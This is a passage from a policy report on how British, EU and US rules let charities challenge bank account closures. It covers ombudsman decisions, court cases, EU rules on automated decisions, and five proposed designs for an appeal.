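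| Aldermoor gave wrong information when it applied, and the bank would otherwise have refused it | Soon after a notice, which must go out without delay | Yes, specifically |

The new rules thus help a charity least when a bank suspects it of a crime, although a mistaken suspicion is the error the charity most needs to correct. They help most when the bank finds the charity expensive or embarrassing to serve.

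### How many charities complain

All respondents to the CFG survey of 2026 had experienced at least one banking problem, but 58% had made no complaint to their bank in the previous two years. Another 12% had made a complaint that the bank resolved, and 8% had made one that remained unresolved. The published figures do not account for the other 22%. Of those who reported a clear outcome, 60% had their complaint resolved.

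Some volunteers did not complain because they had no time, and others because they had complained before and expected nothing from a new complaint. Nearly two-thirds of respondents had never heard of the Consumer Duty, the FCA's rule that firms must act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers.

Two years earlier 64% had complained, according to Charity Finance Group's *Communicating with your bank* (2026). The share may have fallen because fewer charities had trouble changing signatories in 2026. It may also have fallen because charities had given up complaining, or because more of the respondents were volunteers. The figures cover complaints of every kind, including those about branch closures and fees, and most respondents ran youth groups, so they are a weak guide to what happens when an aid charity loses its account.

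### What the ombudsman has decided

The Financial Ombudsman Service publishes numbered decisions without the customer's name. Six decisions on closing charities' accounts all involve "Know Your Customer" or safeguarding reviews, in which a bank checks that its information about a customer is up to date.

Barclays admitted its mistake in three of the Financial Ombudsman Service decisions. In *DRN-5097965*, it had received the charity's forms and wanted more information, but closed the accounts too soon. In *DRN-5579862*, two of its teams had misunderstood each other, and it accepted that the charity was in no way at fault. In *DRN-4712137*, it reopened the account and offered £150, while the trustees said they had lost more than £11,000 in donations.

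The facts were disputed in two other cases. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4902800*, a charity told the service that it never knew Barclays had written to it. In the service's *DRN-3519833*, a trustee said that she had completed HSBC's review and sent every document but kept receiving letters.

HSBC won most of the remaining case, Financial Ombudsman Service decision *DRN-5574812*. The charity had an income below £200 a year and less than £100 in the bank. HSBC first wrote on 14 July 2023 that it needed to confirm some details. A trustee struggled with the website and visited branches several times. On 13 October, the bank gave notice that it would close the account on 21 December. The trustee learned only on 24 October, 102 days after the first letter, that the missing details were about the other trustees. He asked for more time because his health was poor and he spent winters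 abroad, but the bank refused.

The ombudsman found that HSBC was entitled to the information and had allowed a reasonable period to provide it, but ordered the bank to pay £75 for poor service. The decision is defensible, since other trustees could have collected the details. But most of the period had passed before the charity knew what to collect, and HSBC could easily have included a list in its first letter. The ombudsman accepted the bank's explanation that it does not provide such a list at the start, partly because customers' answers can lead to further questions.

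These cases show that banks have closed charities' accounts through administrative error, and that a charity can prove it. They are not a representative sample of closures, because each had already gone through the bank's complaints process and the service's own investigator. The rulings also concern paperwork, so they cannot show how often software alerts lead to mistakes.

#### A refusal the charity could not see into

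One decision concerns a religious charity that applied to Starling Bank in August 2023. The bank said only that the charity was outside the limits it could support. An investigator sided with the bank. The charity objected that, without knowing the reason, it could not tell whether it had suffered discrimination.

The ombudsman then read Starling's confidential reasons, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5287190*. He concluded that the bank had not made the appropriate checks with the correct organisations, and had probably treated the charity differently because it was religious. Only a court can decide whether Starling broke the Equality Act, but he found its conduct unreasonable.

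The charity received £150 but no account. After asking the charity further questions, the ombudsman thought it was unlikely to have met Starling's criteria even after a fair review. The charity had by then found accounts elsewhere, but it never learned what Starling's criteria were.

#### What the awards are worth

The ombudsman ordered Barclays to pay a total of £400 for closing the accounts too soon, including £250 it had already paid, plus simple interest of 8% a year on the money the charity could not reach. The charity's treasurer had asked for £5,000. The ombudsman refused to make the bank replace £55 of missed donations because the service usually treats such gifts as delayed rather than lost, and charities can ask regular donors to pay again. She could not award compensation for distress because the treasurer was not the customer and a charity cannot feel distress.

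She did order an apology letter that the treasurer could show donors, stating that the closure was the bank's error and not the charity's. A charity that depends on donors' trust may value this more than £150.

On a balance of £60,000 frozen for five weeks, interest at 8% comes to about £460. The harm is far greater for a hospital that cannot pay its nurses, but the award does not depend on it. In another dispute, a charity also received less than its claimed loss, getting £750 after saying a failed computer system had cost it at least £5,000, according to Civil Society's *CAF Bank pays charity customer £750 after complaint to ombudsman*.

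The awards also do little to change a bank's incentives, though that is not their purpose. The hypothetical relief charity described earlier cost its bank £940 a year. If 42% of wrongly closed customers complained and 60% of them won £400, the bank would expect to pay about £100 for each wrongful closure. These rates extrapolate well beyond the survey figures, but the expected payment would have to be about nine times as large to offset one year's saving.

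### Going to court

The ombudsman can consider fairness, but courts mostly look at the contract, and contracts give banks wide powers. In *Yasin Al-Yasin v Starling Bank Limited* (2025), an individual asked the High Court on 12 February to stop the closure of his two accounts that day. Starling had given him 28 days' notice and then two more weeks, less than the two months in its terms, and had cited only regulatory reasons. At the hearing, its barrister revealed that a suspicious activity report existed. Starling's terms allowed it to close an account without notice if it suspected criminal use. The judge held that the report was enough to show suspicion, which gave Starling a complete defence to the claim for breach of contract.

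The customer, who had no lawyer, therefore learned the decisive fact during the hearing, which he lost. QEB Hollis Whiteman's *POCA Advisory Newsletter* (2026), by a group of barristers, describes the "wide berth" that courts give banks over financial crime and suggests that the hurdles to disclosing a report can cause delay. Under a contract made since April 2026, the bank would also have to show reasonable grounds for its suspicion. It is unsettled whether a report alone would be enough.

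The judge added that claims of discrimination under the Equality Act belong in the County Court, so a mosque that believed a bank had closed its account because of its religion would have to bring that claim there.

However, these reports do not always have to stay confidential. NatWest froze accounts belonging to David Lonsdale, a barrister, in March and December 2017 and then gave notice to close them. He sued and asked to see the reports the bank had made about him. The bank objected that this might be tipping off, but it had no evidence that it would be. The reports were about 16 and seven months old, and the judge saw nothing to suggest that they still had to be confidential. She allowed him to inspect them after giving the NCA time to object. According to Legal Futures' *Barrister wins right to see reports his bank made to police*, the case then settled, and Lonsdale said the NCA was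 content for him to read them.

Lonsdale could argue his own case in the High Court, but few charities can afford a lawyer to argue theirs. Courts also tend to side with banks. In *Uzbekov v Revolut*, the High Court struck out a closure claim because the benefit to the customer would have been too small, according to TLT's *Account closure claim struck out by High Court*.

### Automated decisions in Europe

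European Union law approaches the problem through the use of software. From 10 July 2027, Article 76 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, the EU's new anti-money-laundering rulebook, will let banks take decisions that result from automated processes or AI on three conditions:

- The system uses only data the bank obtained through customer due diligence.
- A decision to start, refuse or keep a customer relationship, or to change how much due diligence a customer faces, has "meaningful human intervention".
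- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

If Larkfield were a mosque in Dublin, a person would have to properly consider any increase in its risk rating that led to more frequent reviews, and the mosque could ask why the rating had gone up. These protections start much earlier than the British ones, which apply only when the bank ends the contract.

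The Regulation's wording leaves room for argument. A bank could claim that a closure did not result from an automated process because an analyst signed it, even if the analyst only approved the software's recommendation. The list of decisions that require human involvement does not include delaying an existing customer's payments. Because the Article is about personal data, a bank might also argue that it does not cover decisions about organisations, although the right to an explanation belongs to "the customer", which the wording does not limit to individuals. Guidance may help with these questions. In June 2026 the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority consulted on draft guidelines for monitoring customers, according to QEB Hollis Whiteman.

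General data protection law is weaker for charities. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people safeguards against decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing, including the right to contest the decision and have a person review it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, and the same reasoning might apply to a risk score that staff always follow. Britain rewrote its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept rights to information, human intervention and challenge.

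These rights belong to individuals, so a trustee could use them over a score attached to their own name, but Larkfield could not use them over the mosque's rating. A request for personal data may also fail, because exemptions protect information whose disclosure would prejudice the detection of crime. In the NatWest case, Lonsdale also asked for his personal data, but only the request to inspect the reports succeeded.

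### The American position

American customers have fewer rights. No federal law gives a charity a general right to notice of a closure or to the reason for it, and account agreements commonly let the bank end the relationship when it likes. Credit rules require lenders to explain why they refuse a loan, and individuals can dispute errors in the reports that banks buy to screen new applicants, but neither protection helps a relief charity whose bank has closed its current account. No national body can order a bank to pay a customer, as the British ombudsman can.

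American secrecy rules are also stricter. A bank cannot reveal a suspicious activity report, or information that would reveal one, whether or not doing so would harm an investigation. It must refuse to produce one even in a private lawsuit, so a customer in Lonsdale's position would not have seen the bank's reports about him.

The regulators' September 2026 statement made clear that this secrecy does not cover everything. Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that regulators have left explanations to banks' discretion and should make them mandatory. According to American Banker's *Lissele Pratt*, Pratt co-founded Capitalixe, a payments and banking advisory firm, and so has a commercial interest in access to banking.

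Banks have little incentive to explain closures voluntarily, because an explanation carries a small legal risk and invites a dispute, while silence carries almost no risk. Merely permitting them to give reasons will therefore change few closure letters, which is the argument for requiring it. The main objection is that criminals could learn from the reasons which behaviour to avoid. Regulators could reduce that danger by requiring banks to disclose the facts behind a closure but not the thresholds. For example, a bank could tell Larkfield that its cash deposits prompted questions without revealing that the rule counts three deposits in 21 days. Another objection is that a bank whose only reason is a report would have to say something false or break the law, so any mandate would need an exception like the British one.

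Demand for explanations of account closures is growing. Berry (2026) reports in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 American consumers had abruptly lost accounts in recent months. That figure covers individuals, not nonprofits. The 2025 executive order on fair banking calls for objective, case-by-case decisions, but customers can hardly check whether a decision met that standard without an explanation.

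### Five ways to design an appeal

The first design is a reviewer who may read material that the customer cannot. Britain already has one in the Financial Ombudsman Service. Under the rule quoted in its *DRN-5739583*, the ombudsman may "accept information in confidence" and give the other side only an edited version or summary. A customer who does not know the accusation cannot answer it, but the Starling decision suggests a partial remedy, because the ombudsman put questions to the charity and used the answers. A reviewer who sees a report about the payment to Port Sudan can ask Larkfield who runs the clinic without saying why.

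Delay is the larger problem. The charities in the Starling case and the two long decisions on closures waited well over a year for a final answer. A specialist panel could aim to decide within the 90-day notice period. The Charity Finance Group's 2024 survey implies roughly 7,100 closures a year. If a fifth of these went to appeal, and each appeal took ten hours at £60 an hour, the panel would cost about £850,000 a year. By comparison, the Treasury expects the new notice rules, which cover customers of all kinds, to cost payment firms £76.1 million over ten years.

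Keeping the account open during an appeal prevents most of the harm, and doing so for every appellant avoids hinting that the bank has filed a report. Courts can order a bank to keep an account open. An Australian customer, Merciful Group, won an interim injunction that stopped Suncorp Bank from closing its account while the case went ahead, according to Allens' *Rare guidance from the NSW Supreme Court* (2025). A guilty customer could use the time to move money. Temporary limits on the account would reduce this risk, but they would not suit a charity like Aldermoor, the invented relief charity. Keeping Aldermoor's account open for six months would cost the bank about £470.

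Winning an appeal at one bank does not change what other banks see, so shared databases need correcting too. Al-Yasin claimed that he lost a new account at Halifax because Starling had given it misleading information. The judge found no evidence of this, and saw no legal claim even if it had happened. Halifax had apparently noticed the restriction on his Starling account during the switching process. Finsbury Park Mosque had to sue for libel to correct its World-Check entry. A cheaper remedy than suing would be a rule requiring a bank that reverses a decision to tell everyone to whom it had passed the marker, and requiring database owners to check a disputed entry by a fixed date.

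Compensation comes after the harm and does not give the customer an account. Awards that reflected proven losses, such as rent owed on a shelter or penalties owed to suppliers, would still give banks a reason to check before closing an account. Small fixed sums are quick to award but give banks little reason to check.

A customer with a legal right to an account can get one without first overturning a bank's reasons for closing the old one. The Muslim News reports that Belgium, France and Italy have such a right and the UK does not. In France the right is called *droit au compte*, and it covers organisations as well as people. An applicant who has no account and has been refused one by a bank can go to the central bank, the Banque de France, which names a bank that must open one. The process takes days once the papers are complete. The chosen bank provides a set of basic services and can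 close the account only on listed grounds, which include suspected illegal use.

The Muslim Charities Forum wants Britain to adopt something similar. It argues in *Unfair Banking Practices Are Strangling Charities* that a recognised right would prevent charities from being left without any account. It called the Treasury's reforms a strong starting point but said they do not go far enough.

A French-style right to hold an account would help a British mosque that six banks had refused, and it would spread such customers across banks instead of concentrating them at one, as happened at Merchants Bank of California. It would help Aldermoor less, because basic services centre on domestic and euro payments, and the right does not oblige a correspondent bank in New York to process dollar payments to Yemen.

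| Design | Speed | Effect on secrecy | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer cleared to see reports | Over a year in the published cases; perhaps 90 days with a specialist panel | Keeps reports secret, but the customer argues half-blind | Public or industry, for reviewers' time |
| Account open during appeal | Immediate | Reveals nothing if it applies to everyone | The bank, and the public if criminal money escapes |
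| Correction of shared databases | Months or years by lawsuit; weeks with a deadline | No conflict for entries based on public sources | Database owners and banks |
| Compensation | After the harm | None | The bank, though awards are small |
| Legal right to an account | Days in France | No reasons needed to obtain an account | The bank that has to accept the customer |

The best combination for most charities would be a specific reason for the closure, a limited account that stays open, and a cleared reviewer who decides before the notice expires. Banks could already provide the first two without a change in the law, including to customers whose contracts predate the new rules.
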